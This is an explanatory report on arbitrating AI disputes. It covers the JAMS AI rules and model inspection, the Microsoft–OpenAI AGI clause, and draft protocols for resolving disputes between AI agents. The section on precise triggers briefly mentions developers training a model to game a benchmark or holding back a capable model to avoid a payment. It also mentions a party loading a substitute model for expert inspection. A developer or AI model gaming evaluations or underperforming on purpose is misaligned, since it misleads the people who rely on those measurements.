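JAMS (2024), a large American arbitration provider, has written rules for AI disputes and a model clause that companies can copy into their contracts. The clause sends the parties first to mediation, where a neutral person helps them negotiate but cannot impose a result, and then to "final and binding arbitration". It also lets the arbitrator, rather than a court, decide whether a dispute falls under the clause. If Osmund sues anyway, the Federal Arbitration Act, a 1925 statute that covers most commercial arbitration in the United States, requires a judge to pause the lawsuit if Larkfield asks. The judge can also order Osmund to arbitrate, but will normally decide first whether the two companies agreed to arbitration.

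The model clause has a blank for the seat, the arbitration's legal home. Hearings can take place elsewhere or online, but the courts of the seat supervise the case and can annul the award. The seat also affects rights of appeal. If it is London, the loser may ask the High Court for permission to appeal on a point of English law, unless the contract excludes such appeals, whereas a San Francisco seat normally allows no appeal to the courts on a point of law.

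The parties then choose who will decide. Under the JAMS rules, the default is a single arbitrator. If the companies can't agree on one, JAMS sends them a list of at least five candidates it has approved for technical disputes. Each side may strike two names and ranks the rest, and the remaining candidate with the best combined ranking becomes the arbitrator. At least one candidate always remains, so neither side can block an appointment. For a panel of three, the list has at least ten names and each side may strike three.

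The companies then exchange the documents they rely on, and each may question one of the other's witnesses under oath before the hearing. Under the JAMS timetable, they have 75 days from the first conference with the arbitrator to gather factual evidence and 105 days for expert evidence. The hearing must start within 60 days of the 75-day cutoff, and the award is due 30 days after the hearing closes. If the hearing lasts a week, the companies should have the award less than six months after the first conference, compared with about three years to reach a trial in San Francisco's federal court. But the arbitrator can extend the deadlines for good cause, and the timetable doesn't count the weeks spent choosing an arbitrator.

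Osmund may not be able to wait six months for access to a model that its engineers use every day. It can ask for an emergency arbitrator, whom JAMS usually appoints within 24 hours, and request an order restoring access while the case continues. If Larkfield doesn't attend the hearing, the arbitrator may hold it anyway, although Osmund would still have to prove its claim.

The award is a signed document that decides each claim and gives brief reasons. It can order a refund, or order Larkfield to turn the service back on. The parties can also agree in advance to limit what the arbitrator can award. For example, they could agree that any refund will be between $1 million and $1.8 million, without telling the arbitrator. If the arbitrator then awards $2.3 million, Osmund gets $1.8 million. Alternatively, each company submits a figure and the arbitrator has to choose one of them. If Osmund asks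 for $2 million, Larkfield offers $1.2 million, and the arbitrator thinks $1.5 million is right, Osmund gets $1.2 million because Larkfield's figure is closer. This gives both sides a reason to propose a moderate figure, but if the arbitrator has seen the figures, the award comes without written reasons.

### What courts will enforce

If Larkfield pays, no court needs to be involved. If it refuses, Osmund has a year under the Federal Arbitration Act to ask a court to confirm the award. Once confirmed, the award becomes a judgment, and Osmund can have Larkfield's assets seized as it could after a trial.

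Larkfield has three months to ask the court to annul the award instead. The Act allows this only if someone obtained the award by corruption or fraud, an arbitrator was corrupt or evidently biased, the arbitrators conducted the hearing unfairly (for instance, by refusing to hear important evidence), or they exceeded the powers the parties gave them.

The Act's list does not include mistakes of law or fact. In *Oxford Health Plans v. Sutter* (2013), the US Supreme Court held that a judge may ask only whether the arbitrator even arguably interpreted the contract. "The arbitrator's construction holds, however good, bad, or ugly," Justice Elena Kagan wrote. So if an arbitrator decides that scoring data is not a way "to train a competing model", Larkfield is bound by that reading even if most judges would reject it. The Court had already held, in *Hall Street v. Mattel* (2008), that parties cannot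 add grounds to the Act's list by contract. They can appeal privately to other arbitrators, an option JAMS offers, but only if both sides agree to it.

The New York Convention of 1958 provides similar enforcement for awards between companies in different countries. More than 170 states belong to it, including the United States and China. Suppose Larkfield keeps its money in Singapore. Osmund can take the award and the arbitration agreement to a court there. The court must enforce the award unless Larkfield proves that the agreement was invalid, that Larkfield had no proper notice or no chance to present its case, that the award covers matters outside the clause, that the panel or procedure was not the one the parties had agreed to, or that the award is not yet binding or a court at the seat has annulled it. The Singapore court can also refuse on its own initiative if local law does not allow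 arbitration of the subject or if enforcement would violate public policy.

No treaty on court judgments reaches nearly as far. For an American and a Chinese developer, enforcement abroad may be a better reason to arbitrate than speed. But the public-policy exception could matter more for AI than for most goods. An order to pay $2.3 million is routine, but an order to restore a foreign company's access to a powerful model might conflict with export controls, and a court could then refuse to enforce it.

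Arbitration therefore keeps judges from deciding the dispute itself but still relies on them for enforcement. Arbitrators can't seize a bank account. They also need a court's help when an outsider, such as the company that hosts Osmund's servers, ignores a demand for records, or when Larkfield ignores an emergency order. If the parties have no assets in any country whose courts would enforce an award, the award would be little more than an opinion.

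### Inspecting a model under the JAMS rules

Most of the JAMS AI rules repeat the organisation's ordinary commercial rules. The main difference concerns evidence from inside an AI system. Osmund would have to let one or more experts inspect its models, software, hardware and training data, but only in a secure environment that Osmund sets up. The experts could not take or send anything out, so Larkfield would not get a copy. The arbitration lawyer Winter-Barker (2024) points out in *JAMS Publishes Artificial Intelligence Arbitration Rules, but Are They Fit for Purpose?* that Larkfield's own lawyers would not see the material either. Larkfield would therefore depend entirely on the experts.

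The choice of experts therefore matters, and JAMS changed its rules on it within two months. Under the first version, from April 2024, both sides had to agree on any expert who would inspect an AI system or give an opinion on it, and the arbitrator chose if they could not. Winter-Barker objected that lawyers need their own expert to help prepare a technical case. He also worried that the arbitrators, who set the experts' questions, might not know enough to ask the right ones. Since June 2024, according to JAMS's summary of the revisions, the arbitrator appoints experts when the parties jointly request it. The companies then split the cost, though the arbitrator can shift it later, and the expert answers only the arbitrator's questions. Without a joint request, each side can presumably send its own expert, which removes much of Winter-Barker's objection.

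The inspection rule protects Osmund's secrets better than it protects Larkfield from deception. Osmund builds the environment and decides what to load into it, so an expert could spend a week examining a model that Osmund trained just for the inspection. An arbitrator can draw adverse conclusions from a breach of the rules, or in an extreme case decide the issue against the offender, but only if somebody discovers the substitution. Taken literally, the ban on removing "information" would also prevent the expert from reporting any findings. An arbitrator would surely not read it that way, but it would still help the parties to agree beforehand on what the report may contain.

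Larkfield also has secrets, including its method of detecting distillation. The protective order that JAMS attaches to the rules has two levels of secrecy. Employees of the other company may see "Confidential" material if they reasonably need it for the case. "Highly Confidential" material, which includes trade secrets and research, may go to the other company's lawyers in the case and to experts who have signed an undertaking, but not to its executives or engineers. Nobody may use either kind outside the case. Larkfield could therefore explain its detection method to an expert working for Osmund without revealing it to Osmund's engineers, who might use it to avoid detection. The protection still depends on the expert keeping the method secret, even if they later work for another developer.

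The outcome is also confidential. According to JAMS's comparison of its ordinary and AI rules, the ordinary rules require only JAMS and the arbitrator to keep a case confidential. The AI rules extend this duty to the parties and their lawyers, except when they need to go to court over the award or the law requires disclosure.

If a company's contract provides for JAMS arbitration but names no particular rules, the AI rules apply to any "AI-related" dispute, even if the company never chose them. JAMS defines AI as a machine-based system that can complete tasks that "would otherwise require cognition". Winter-Barker notes that this might include a computer that merely stores information, and that a party could use the definition to deny the other side's lawyers access to ordinary company systems.

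Nobody appears to have published a case under the JAMS AI rules. The rules' creators wrote on Mondaq, a site for legal articles, that JAMS was seeing a growing number of AI-related disputes, but they gave no count. Because secrecy is so strict, the rules may be in use despite the lack of published cases, but without such cases outsiders can't tell whether the inspections work.

The American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrations* (2025) summarises nine disputes brought to the association, without naming the parties. Most are ordinary, such as a customer seeking a refund because an AI sales tool failed to double its revenue. In the one closest to Larkfield's complaint, an AI company accused a third party of building an unauthorised interface to its platform and profiting from it after a warning letter. The summaries give the claims but not the defences or results, so they show that companies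 arbitrate such disputes but not how well arbitration resolves them.

### Asking an expert one question

Osmund and Larkfield may not need a full arbitration if they disagree about a single fact, such as whether outputs from Larkfield's model are in a particular training set. They can have a specialist named in the contract decide it, which is called expert determination. Companies commonly do this after a takeover, when an accountant calculates the final price.

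An arbitrator acts much like a judge, hearing both sides and deciding on the evidence and arguments they present. An expert can investigate independently, rely on personal knowledge, and answer without a hearing, unless the contract requires one. A Delaware court explained in *Penton v. Informa* (2018) that an expert resolves a specific factual dispute within the expert's specialty, while an arbitrator can decide a whole legal claim and grant a remedy. The powers given in the contract matter more than the label, though careful drafters state that the specialist acts "as an expert and not as an arbitrator".

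In practice, expert determination differs most from arbitration when the loser refuses to comply. The New York Convention does not cover an expert's answer, and the Federal Arbitration Act's enforcement shortcuts generally do not either. The winner has to sue for breach of contract, although the lawsuit should be short because the parties promised to accept the answer. English courts will not reopen the answer merely because the expert made a mistake, but they will intervene if there was fraud or if the expert departed from the instructions, for example by examining the wrong training set. A party can also sue the expert for negligence unless the contract prevents it, whereas English law gives arbitrators immunity.

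Expert determination is cheap because it leaves so much out, so the contract has to separate the technical question from other issues. For example, an expert could suitably be asked whether Osmund's training set contained Larkfield's outputs. Asking whether Osmund trained a competing model is riskier, because the expert would also have to interpret the contract and might understand it no better than the parties do.

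### The AGI clause

For nearly seven years, a clause in Microsoft and OpenAI's contract depended on a much harder question, whether OpenAI had reached artificial general intelligence (AGI). OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI and got access to its technology. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, by the software developer Willison (2026), quotes OpenAI's announcement that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies". The clause let OpenAI cut off Microsoft's access once OpenAI's board determined that the company had reached AGI. According to The Decoder's *Microsoft is reportedly barred from building its own AGI until 2030*, the clause was meant to keep a technology that might transform the world out of the hands of a single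 profit-seeking company.

OpenAI's contract with Microsoft was secret, and reports of its terms on AGI do not fully agree. In December 2024 The Information, a technology news outlet, described documents under which OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. According to The Decoder's summary of a later report by the same outlet, this test was added to the original clause when Microsoft invested $10 billion in 2023. The test was called "Sufficient AGI", and Microsoft's share of the required profits was $92 billion.

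As The Decoder explains, OpenAI's systems only had to be capable of earning $100 billion, though many people took this to mean that OpenAI had to earn it first. The board would decide whether the systems were capable of this, but Microsoft had to approve the method. A Microsoft memo from January 2023 confirms that $92 billion was the company's target return, but not that it was used as a test of AGI. California Insider reported on the memo from the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. The target would also grow by 20% a year from 2025, on top of inflation, so it would more than double in about four years. If the test followed the target, the intelligence required for "Sufficient AGI" would have kept rising for reasons unrelated to AI.

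OpenAI had an interest in declaring AGI early. Fortune (2025) reports that before October 2025, OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI. Microsoft reportedly feared a premature declaration. Its right to approve the profit calculation would have given it some protection, but apparently only under the profit test. Under the original test, OpenAI would have been ruling on its own claim.

In 2025 OpenAI wanted to restructure its for-profit arm, partly to prepare for selling shares to the public. It needed Microsoft's consent, which gave Microsoft leverage. The Decoder reported that Microsoft withheld consent because it wanted to remove the AGI clause and extend its rights to OpenAI's technology beyond 2030. OpenAI wanted to keep the clause and reduce the 20% of its revenue that it paid to Microsoft. Microsoft could threaten to stall, since the existing contract already gave it a share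 of revenue and future profits. Rumours circulated that OpenAI might accuse Microsoft of anti-competitive behaviour. The companies also discussed replacing AGI with "artificial superintelligence", which would have raised the threshold without making it clearer.

OpenAI and Microsoft signed a non-binding memorandum in September 2025, as Windows Central's *OpenAI won't sever its ties with Microsoft, even after declaring AGI* recounts, and a full agreement on 28 October. OpenAI (2025) announced that an independent expert panel would now have to verify any declaration of AGI. OpenAI still had to make the declaration, so Microsoft apparently could not call on the panel until it did.

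The agreement also reduced what Microsoft could lose from the panel's decision. Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products until 2032, even those created after AGI. A finding that AGI had been reached would end the revenue share and Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which would otherwise run until 2030. Microsoft's exclusive rights would also last only until AGI. At a share of 20%, $2 billion a year depended on the decision for each $10 billion of OpenAI's annual revenue, which gave both companies a strong interest in who sat on the panel.

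No membership list was ever made public, and there is no sign that the panel met. The Decoder complained in *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* and *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless* that the companies had published no names, criteria or clear definition of AGI. A joint statement of 27 February 2026, quoted by Willison, confirmed that the contract defined AGI and that the definition and the process for applying it had not changed, but the companies still didn't reveal the definition.

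Two months later they made the question largely irrelevant by amending their agreement. OpenAI (2026) announced on 27 April 2026 that its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", at the same percentage but with a total cap. Microsoft's licence to models and products would still run through 2032 but would no longer be exclusive.

Willison concluded from the phrase about technology progress that the AGI clause no longer applied, and The Verge reached the same conclusion. Both inferred this, since the announcement contains no reference to AGI or the panel. The inference is well supported for the revenue share, which no longer depends on AGI, and for the exclusive licence, which no longer exists. But the announcement doesn't cover Microsoft's rights to research methods. Unless the unpublished contract does, a finding of AGI could in principle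 still end those rights before 2030.

### When experts can settle a technical question

Other industries have tied large payments to uncertain events with less trouble. *OpenAI's AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract*, a Reuters column published before the April amendment, compares the AGI clause with catastrophe bonds. Investors in these bonds lose money to an insurer if a disaster strikes. Some early bonds had unclear terms, and after a hurricane in 2008 a reinsurer and its bondholders fought in court for five years over what the bond covered. Issuers have since moved towards triggers that anyone can check, such as wind speed at a particular location. Similarly, in a drug company merger, the buyer may owe an extra payment if the US Food and Drug Administration approves a drug by a certain date.

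An expert can check a wind gauge because the parties have already agreed on what counts, where to measure it and what reading triggers a payment. The phrase "outperform humans at most economically valuable work" doesn't specify any of this. The Reuters columnist asks whether anyone could measure it before companies put the system to work, and how to value many kinds of job. A panel would have had to choose a list of occupations and a standard of performance before testing, and those choices might have determined the answer.

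The companies' leaders disagreed about what counted as AGI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on a podcast in late 2025 that "we built AGI" and that people hadn't really noticed. Satya Nadella of Microsoft dismissed such claims as benchmark-hacking and proposed waiting for the world economy to grow by 10% a year. Each view suited its holder's finances, since Altman's would have ended OpenAI's payments to Microsoft soon, while Nadella's might have preserved them for decades. A panel asked to settle that disagreement would have been writing part of the deal, which engineers have no special qualification to do.

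The profit test shows that adding a number is not enough to prevent disagreement. An accountant can check whether a system has already generated $100 billion, but not whether it could. That depends on future prices, competitors, regulation and the cost of computing, so two honest experts could give very different answers.

Precise triggers have two weaknesses. A trigger may not match the actual loss, as when a hurricane destroys a city but the chosen gauge records a moderate wind, and the insurer receives no payment. A trigger may also depend on something that one side controls. When Bristol Myers Squibb bought the drug company Celgene, it promised Celgene's shareholders about $6.4 billion more if regulators approved three drugs by set dates. One approval came 36 days late. The date was clear, but the investors' representative sued, alleging that Bristol Myers Squibb had failed to pursue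 approval diligently. An AI benchmark would have both weaknesses. A developer could train a model for the test without making it more useful, or hold back a capable model to avoid a payment.

A vague trigger can still be a reasonable choice when a precise test would measure the wrong thing. Arbitrators regularly decide whether a company made "reasonable efforts", a phrase no clearer than "most economically valuable work", and the parties get a final answer, though other arbitrators might have decided differently. But arbitrators can use earlier cases and trade practice to interpret "reasonable efforts", whereas nobody had ever ruled on AGI, so the outcome would have depended heavily on who sat on the panel. If companies insist on a vague trigger, they should at least choose the experts, or a neutral body to appoint them, before either side knows which answer it will want.

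Microsoft and OpenAI eventually replaced the uncertain event with a date and a cap. Both are easy to check, but OpenAI gave up the chance that its payments would end early. The same problem may arise with Amazon's investment in OpenAI, part of which could depend on whether OpenAI goes public or achieves AGI, according to a report cited by Reuters.

### Disputes and people that arbitration leaves out

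Arbitration requires both parties' consent. If a company collects Larkfield's outputs through a reseller and never signs anything with Larkfield, Larkfield can't make it arbitrate. JAMS accepts cases in which the parties agree to arbitrate after the dispute begins, so Goodwin slightly overstates the point in warning that an arbitration clause must be in the contract before anything goes wrong. But once a dispute has begun, one side usually expects to benefit from a public trial or from delay, and will refuse.

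An award also doesn't bind outsiders. If Osmund and Larkfield arbitrate over a broken safety pledge, people the model harmed can still sue, and regulators can still investigate. In *EEOC v. Waffle House* (2002), the Supreme Court allowed a federal agency to sue an employer over its treatment of a worker who had agreed to arbitrate, because the worker's agreement did not bind the agency. This limits how much two companies can settle between themselves, but it also protects the public from a private deal.

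Because arbitration is usually secret, a ruling usually guides only the two companies in the dispute, whereas a court's ruling on what "train a competing model" means would guide every developer with a similar contract. The next arbitrator may decide the opposite without knowing about the first ruling. Large developers that arbitrate often will learn how arbitrators tend to rule, but a start-up in its first case has no way to find out.

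Defenders of secrecy reply that companies would disclose much less without it. *How Building Dispute Resolution into AI Agreements Will Help Prepare* (Abbott and Garrie, 2024) argues that an automatic protective order removes an obstacle to exchanging information early, and that inspection in a controlled environment reduces the risk of leaks. Abbott and Garrie created the JAMS rules, and their article is sponsored content that offers no data. Their argument is still plausible, because if Larkfield expected its detection method to become public, it might drop a good claim rather than prove it.

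That argument justifies protecting the evidence, but the JAMS rules also keep the result secret. An arbitrator could publish an interpretation of the contract with the names and technical details removed. Panels that decide disputes over internet domain names even publish their decisions with the parties' names. Some developers would still object, because a rival might recognise the case or because they want to hide that they lost. The current secrecy also lasts only while the loser complies. If Larkfield refuses to pay, Osmund may have to file the award in court, where the public can often read it, and a company with less to hide can use that prospect as a threat.

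## Arbitration protocols for transactions between AI agents

Osmund and Larkfield could arbitrate because their lawyers had put an arbitration clause in a contract that both companies kept. When two AI agents make a deal in a few seconds, there may be no such document. A payment system records how much one agent paid the other, and an identity system records which agents acted and for whom. The American Arbitration Association explains in *Introducing the Legal Context Protocol* that neither system records the terms, the law that governs them or where a party can complain. Each agent may keep its own record of the terms, but *Identity, Trust, and the Legal Foundations of Agentic Commerce* (Fisher and McCormack, 2026) points out that if the two records differ, nothing shows which is right.

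Legal Context Protocol's *The Problem* compares seven systems that agents use to pay, shop or identify themselves, and it goes too far in crediting none of them with a way to resolve disputes. Someone who pays by card can ask the bank to reverse the charge, and the merchant then bears the loss unless it can prove that the buyer authorised the payment, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine explains in *The Next AI Frontier* (2025). Buyers have less protection when they pay in stablecoins, cryptocurrencies pegged to a currency such as the dollar, because those payments are usually final.

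### Recording the terms

The Legal Context Protocol (LCP) is an attempt to supply the missing record. The American Arbitration Association (AAA) launched it in June 2026 with Integra Ledger, a technology company. The AAA's press release, *AAA® and Industry Leaders Launch Legal Protocol for Agentic Commerce* (2026), lists 17 other founding contributors, including Google, IBM and the stablecoin company Circle.

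Suppose the company that sold processor time to the lab and the map-maker had adopted LCP. It would put a small file with a link to its terms of sale at a fixed address on its website, so that an agent new to the company would know where to look. Legal Context Protocol's *The Standard*, a draft from before the launch, requires a company to provide only that link. The terms must be in a separate file that an agent can download, rather than part of a web page.

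The supplier can also use a standard program to compute a hash of the file containing its terms, which is a string of 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, changing one comma gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash.

The Legal Context Protocol sets out how an agent checks a supplier's terms when buying through x402, a system for paying over the web. When the agent asks to buy, the supplier's request for payment includes a fingerprint of the terms. The agent downloads the terms, computes the fingerprint itself and compares the two. If they match, it saves the terms and pays, and the receipt carries the same fingerprint. The agent has to make the comparison at the moment of purchase because it may rely on a saved copy of the supplier's website file for up to 24 hours, and the terms could change in that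 time.

The supplier delivered only 800 of the 1,000 hours. If it now produces terms that let it deliver 20% less in busy weeks, the map-maker can compute the fingerprint of the copy its agent saved and compare it with the one on the receipt. If that fingerprint matches and the fingerprint of the supplier's version does not, the supplier has changed its terms since the sale. Neither side has to trust the other's records. However, someone must have kept the file, because nobody can reconstruct a document from its fingerprint.

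LCP settles little beyond the wording of an agreement. If the lab and the map-maker had fingerprinted theirs, they could prove that it contained the word "overnight" but would still disagree about whether eight in the morning counted. A fingerprint also can't show that the supplier delivered anything, or that an agent had authority to buy. LCP's stewards accept these limits. The AAA writes that LCP "does not make an agreement enforceable" and only makes it possible to prove what the agreement was.

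Legal Context Protocol's *Examples* lists four levels: a bare link, a fingerprint, a digital signature by the buyer, and a full entry that also names a dispute procedure. A company can comply with the standard by providing only the link, but this leaves no proof of which terms applied.

The examples also come with the claim that an agent gives "affirmative consent" if it finds the terms and goes ahead, which is a bolder legal claim than the AAA's. American courts do not always accept such reasoning even for people. The law firm Proskauer reports that in *Cody v. Jill Acquisition* (2025), a federal court in California refused to send a shopper's claim to arbitration because she had checked out as a guest without adequate notice of the shop's terms. Proskauer also reports that in *Beckett v. Bitcoin Depot* (2026), a court in Indiana enforced an arbitration clause because the customer had accepted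 the terms at a cryptocurrency machine before paying. An agent that downloaded and fingerprinted the terms has a better claim to have seen them than a shopper who ignored a link, but its principal may never have seen them.

### Consent before there is a dispute

The Agent Dispute Resolution Protocol (*ADRP*) has a procedure for running a case, whereas LCP can point to a forum but has no such procedure. Its author, B. Stone, works for SwarmSync.AI, which develops systems for transactions between agents. The current version of ADRP dates from September 2026.

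Before an agent makes any deals, its principal signs an Arbitration Mandate. This file specifies a pool of arbitrators, the governing law, a fee schedule, and what happens to the money if the arbitrators miss their deadline. The file's fingerprint goes into the credential that the agent uses in transactions. A principal can replace its mandate at any time, but the new one applies only to later deals, so the principal can't move an existing deal to a more favorable forum once a dispute looks likely.

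In the first version, every mandate refers to the same pool, and SwarmSync chooses who is in it. A random draw picks the arbitrators for each case by a method that outsiders can check. The draw stops the parties from choosing a favourable arbitrator, but it does not prevent the pool itself from favouring SwarmSync's customers. Stone lists capture of the pool by one operator as a remaining risk. The draft also has no rule for reconciling two mandates that choose different governing laws or different consequences for a missed deadline.

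Only the principal can file a claim, so an agent's flag has no legal effect. The flag lapses after 72 hours for smaller purchases and 14 days for larger ones, and payments in the lowest tier are final, with no dispute period. Requiring the principal to file keeps someone with legal responsibility behind every claim, but if an employee paid $40 an hour spends fifteen minutes checking a flag, a claim for less than $10 costs more to check than it could recover. A principal may appoint a delegate, such as a compliance team, to file for it. The draft doesn't require the delegate to be human, so a principal might try to appoint another program.

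### What code can decide

*ADRP* splits disputes into two classes because proof of what an agent did does not show that it followed its principal's order. Code resolves disputes over whether someone altered the log of the agent's actions, whether the agent's credential had expired, or whether the agent exceeded a limit in its order. Arbitrators decide whether the work was good enough, what an ambiguous order required, and whether a delivery that met the formal requirements was fit for its purpose.

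A buyer can attach automatic checks to an order so that code decides more. A check might require a file to contain 4,000 rows or every date to follow one format. A buyer can also mark an item for human review. If the buyer does not object within the set period, normally 72 hours, its silence counts as approval and the seller gets the money.

The draft is inconsistent about which disputes code should decide and which should go to arbitrators. One provision resolves a dispute automatically if the delivery passes every check, but another requires arbitrators to hear any claim that a delivery was "formally compliant but unfit" for the buyer's purpose. A translation with the right number of pages but nonsensical text would fall under both. The sample code is also incomplete. Stone bars arbitrators from disputes that code can decide and assigns these to a function that is supposed to determine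 who gets the money. But the published function needs an arbitrator's signed ruling and carries out whatever verdict that ruling contains. It has no steps for deciding whether the delivery log was altered or the agent's credential had expired.

Each entry in the delivery log contains the fingerprint of the entry before it, so changing an old entry would break every later link. An arbitrator who finds against the seller therefore leaves the log unchanged and signs a new record that refers to its final fingerprint and states who gets the money. Anyone can confirm offline that the ruling is genuine, but not that it is right. Software that checks the case follows the latest valid ruling by an authorised arbitrator, so an arbitrator who could falsify the time of a signature could change the outcome. Stone proposes independent timestamps to prevent this.

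### An $800 purchase

Suppose the map-maker's agent buys 4,000 Greek street names, converted to the Latin alphabet, for $800. The seller's agent delivers all of them, but uses a different official spelling system from the one on the map-maker's other maps. The order did not name a system and contained no automatic checks. An outside company is holding the $800 in escrow.

The map-maker's agent flags the problem, and an employee files a claim within the 72-hour limit. The filing fee is 10% of the price, or $80. Because the purchase is below $1,000, a panel of AI models hears the case and has four hours to rule. Both sides submit evidence, such as the order and the delivery log. The panel finds that the order was ambiguous and the seller's choice was reasonable, but that the seller's agent could easily have asked. It awards 30% of the price to the map-maker and 70% to the seller, who receive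 $240 and $560 once the escrow company's software has checked the ruling.

The map-maker will probably lose part of its fee as well. In Stone's example, an agent books a $250 hotel room in Portland, Maine, for a principal who meant Portland, Oregon. The panel returns 70% of the price, but the buyer still counts as having lost with a reasonable argument and forfeits half its fee. Under the same rule, the map-maker would lose $40 and end up $200 better off. The losing party also pays the arbitrators 2% of the price, here $16, but the draft does not define which party has lost when a panel splits the money.

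The draft gives two conflicting rules for what happens if the panel misses its four-hour deadline. Under the table of settings, the buyer gets a refund, so the map-maker would get all $800 back. The text below the table recommends keeping the money in escrow and appointing a fallback panel, and forbids treating a missed deadline as an implied ruling on the merits. The text has the better rule, because an automatic refund gives the buyer a reason to overload the arbitrators so that they miss the deadline.

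Either side has 12 hours to appeal. The fee rises by half, to $120, although the draft caps fees in this tier at $100 without specifying whether the cap covers appeals. Five arbitrators from a different part of the pool hear the appeal, at least four must take part, and their ruling is final. Suppose they will either refund the whole price or uphold the first ruling, and a failed appeal costs the map-maker the full $120. Winning would bring it another $560 and its appeal fee back. Appealing is then worthwhile if its chance of winning exceeds 120/(560 + 120), or about 18%, so the fee would deter few appeals other than those with little chance of success.

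Above $1,000, the arbitrators are human and have 24 hours instead of four. The 2% fee on a $1,500 purchase is $30, which a panel of three would share for reading the evidence and ruling within a day. If the buyer loses outright, forfeited filing fees may add at most $150. Few qualified people would do the work for that much, so either the fees would have to rise or the human tier would only work for purchases worth tens of thousands of dollars.

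### Drafts without decided cases

*ADRP* is an Internet-Draft that one person submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), a body that develops internet standards. Anyone can post an Internet-Draft, and posting one does not imply the IETF's approval. *ADRP* expires in March 2027 and covers only business transactions within the United States.

Stone justifies the split between code and arbitrators by claiming that about 40% of cases at Kleros, the token-holder jury service that Ast founded, depend on ambiguous specifications, and that marketplaces such as eBay and Upwork can settle at most 60% to 95% of disputes automatically. These figures are not yet reliable, because the draft cites no data for either claim and its reference for Kleros is the service's home page.

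Stone's doubts about whether buyers will write adequate checks come from a brainstorming panel, thanked in the acknowledgements, of what appear to be AI agents with names such as Archaeologist and EpistemicAuditor. Archaeologist put the chance that a typical order would contain good enough checks at 35–45%, and EpistemicAuditor put it at 25%. These are guesses by language models, but Stone takes the problem seriously enough to require a 90-day trial before general release, in which the system runs alongside real transactions. If it resolves fewer than 60% of disputes automatically by day 60, the whole design must be reviewed. Nobody appears to have published results from such a trial.

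By contrast, an older draft, *Agentic Dispute Protocol* (Kotecha, 2025), lets agents file claims, answer them and submit evidence themselves. The parties choose arbitration, expert determination, mediation or a mixture, and a panel can include both AI models and people. In the sample case, one company's agent claims $5,000 because another company's service took longer than 200 milliseconds to respond, and two AI judges and one human rule on the claim. Letting agents file claims themselves makes tiny claims affordable, but a principal could lose by default because its agent missed a message.

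The draft expired in April 2026. It describes a service by Kotecha's company, Consulate, as the first production deployment but reports no decided case. The 15,420 completed cases it lists for a GPT-4 arbitrator are an invented example to show the format, as is the human arbitrator "Jane Smith". The draft also refers to a "Federal Dispute Act", which does not exist, probably because somebody replaced the word "arbitration" with "dispute" throughout.

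The Legal Context Protocol (LCP) has far stronger backers, but its founding contributors do not necessarily use it, and there seems to be no public dispute that depended on an LCP fingerprint. Some of the surrounding systems are also not ready for it. When LCP's stewards wrote their draft integration guide, LCP had no registered place in the Agentic Commerce Protocol, a system for purchases through AI assistants, so each company's software would handle the fingerprint in its own way.

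### Whether one signature covers every later deal

Suppose a lab signs an Arbitration Mandate in January, and in June its agent buys something from a seller the lab has never heard of, on terms no employee has read. It is unclear whether the seller can require the lab to arbitrate.

In *Agentic Commerce Needs Legal Infrastructure, and The Courts Are Coming* (2026), Bridget McCormack, who heads the AAA, and the law professor David Hoffman argue that the market will not produce the missing rules by itself, and that judges will meanwhile apply doctrines designed for people, with costly and inconsistent results, according to AAA-ICDR's summary. They want the companies that build these systems to settle the rules first. That would bring the AAA business, but their diagnosis is still plausible. The doctrines include assent, notice and intent, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's account of an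 interview with both of them, and each is hard to identify when an agent acts within broad limits set months before.

The January signature is arguably enough. The Federal Arbitration Act covers agreements to arbitrate future disputes, and companies routinely sign framework contracts that govern years of later orders. A party can even agree to arbitrate with others it doesn't yet know. American brokerage firms that join FINRA, their industry's self-regulator, agree to arbitrate business disputes with other members, including firms that join later. Two principals whose mandates name the same pool are in a similar position.

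But brokers know roughly what business they will do with one another, whereas an agent might buy almost anything. Fisher and McCormack observe that the person who sets an agent's limits cannot foresee every counterparty or combination of terms. PYMNTS's *Legal Context Protocol Logs the Terms AI Agents Accept* (2026) similarly notes that a consumer who tells an agent to book a holiday for under $3,000 has approved a budget rather than every choice. The law firm FBT Gibbons asks whether acceptance happens when the user configures the agent or when the agent later clicks, and whether an arbitration clause became part of the deal. Davis Wright Tremaine reported that, as of October 2025, courts had not yet applied the ordinary law of agency to autonomous AI systems.

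*ADRP* has one advantage here over a clause that an agent accepts along with a seller's terms, because the lab itself signed the mandate. If the lab later claims that its agent had no authority to make the purchase, the lab's own consent to arbitration may survive. If only the agent consented, the same claim undermines the arbitration clause as well as the purchase. In *Buckeye Check Cashing v. Cardegna* (2006), the US Supreme Court held that arbitrators decide whether a contract containing an arbitration clause is valid as a whole, but it did not address cases in which the person who signed lacked authority. Courts generally decide those themselves, so the lab and the seller could spend months in court arguing over whether they have to arbitrate.

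The mandate does not remove this risk. Stone calls the mandate a written agreement under the Federal Arbitration Act in one place, but elsewhere he leaves its legal effect to local law and forbids adopters from promising that a court will enforce it. If a party challenges the validity of the mandate system itself, the *ADRP* process stops until an outside forum decides.

A principal can also become bound by a deal after it is made. Under the doctrine of ratification, which McCormack and Hoffman discuss, the lab might have to honour an unauthorised purchase if it learned of the deal and kept the goods. But ratification normally requires the principal to know the important facts of the deal, and a company whose agents make thousands of deals a day will know them for very few. McCormack and Hoffman also expect class actions over errors that agents repeat across thousands or millions of transactions.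 A defect in one mandate could affect every deal made under it.

PYMNTS's *Delaware Proposes New Legal Framework for Autonomous Agents* (2026) reports a proposal for a new type of corporate entity designed for AI agents. Such an entity could presumably sign its own mandate, making it another possible party to a transaction. A seller would then have to find out whether it had any assets.

Principals can make their consent easier to defend by narrowing it. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026) advises companies to specify the type of purchase, amounts, permitted merchants and timing, to define the agent's discretion, and to require approval for riskier transactions. LCP can't hold a transaction for approval, so other software would have to do that. The AAA describes LCP as an audit trail that never blocks a deal, although PYMNTS describes it as halting higher-risk choices until a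 person approves. Each pause for approval also takes up some of the human time that the agent was supposed to save.

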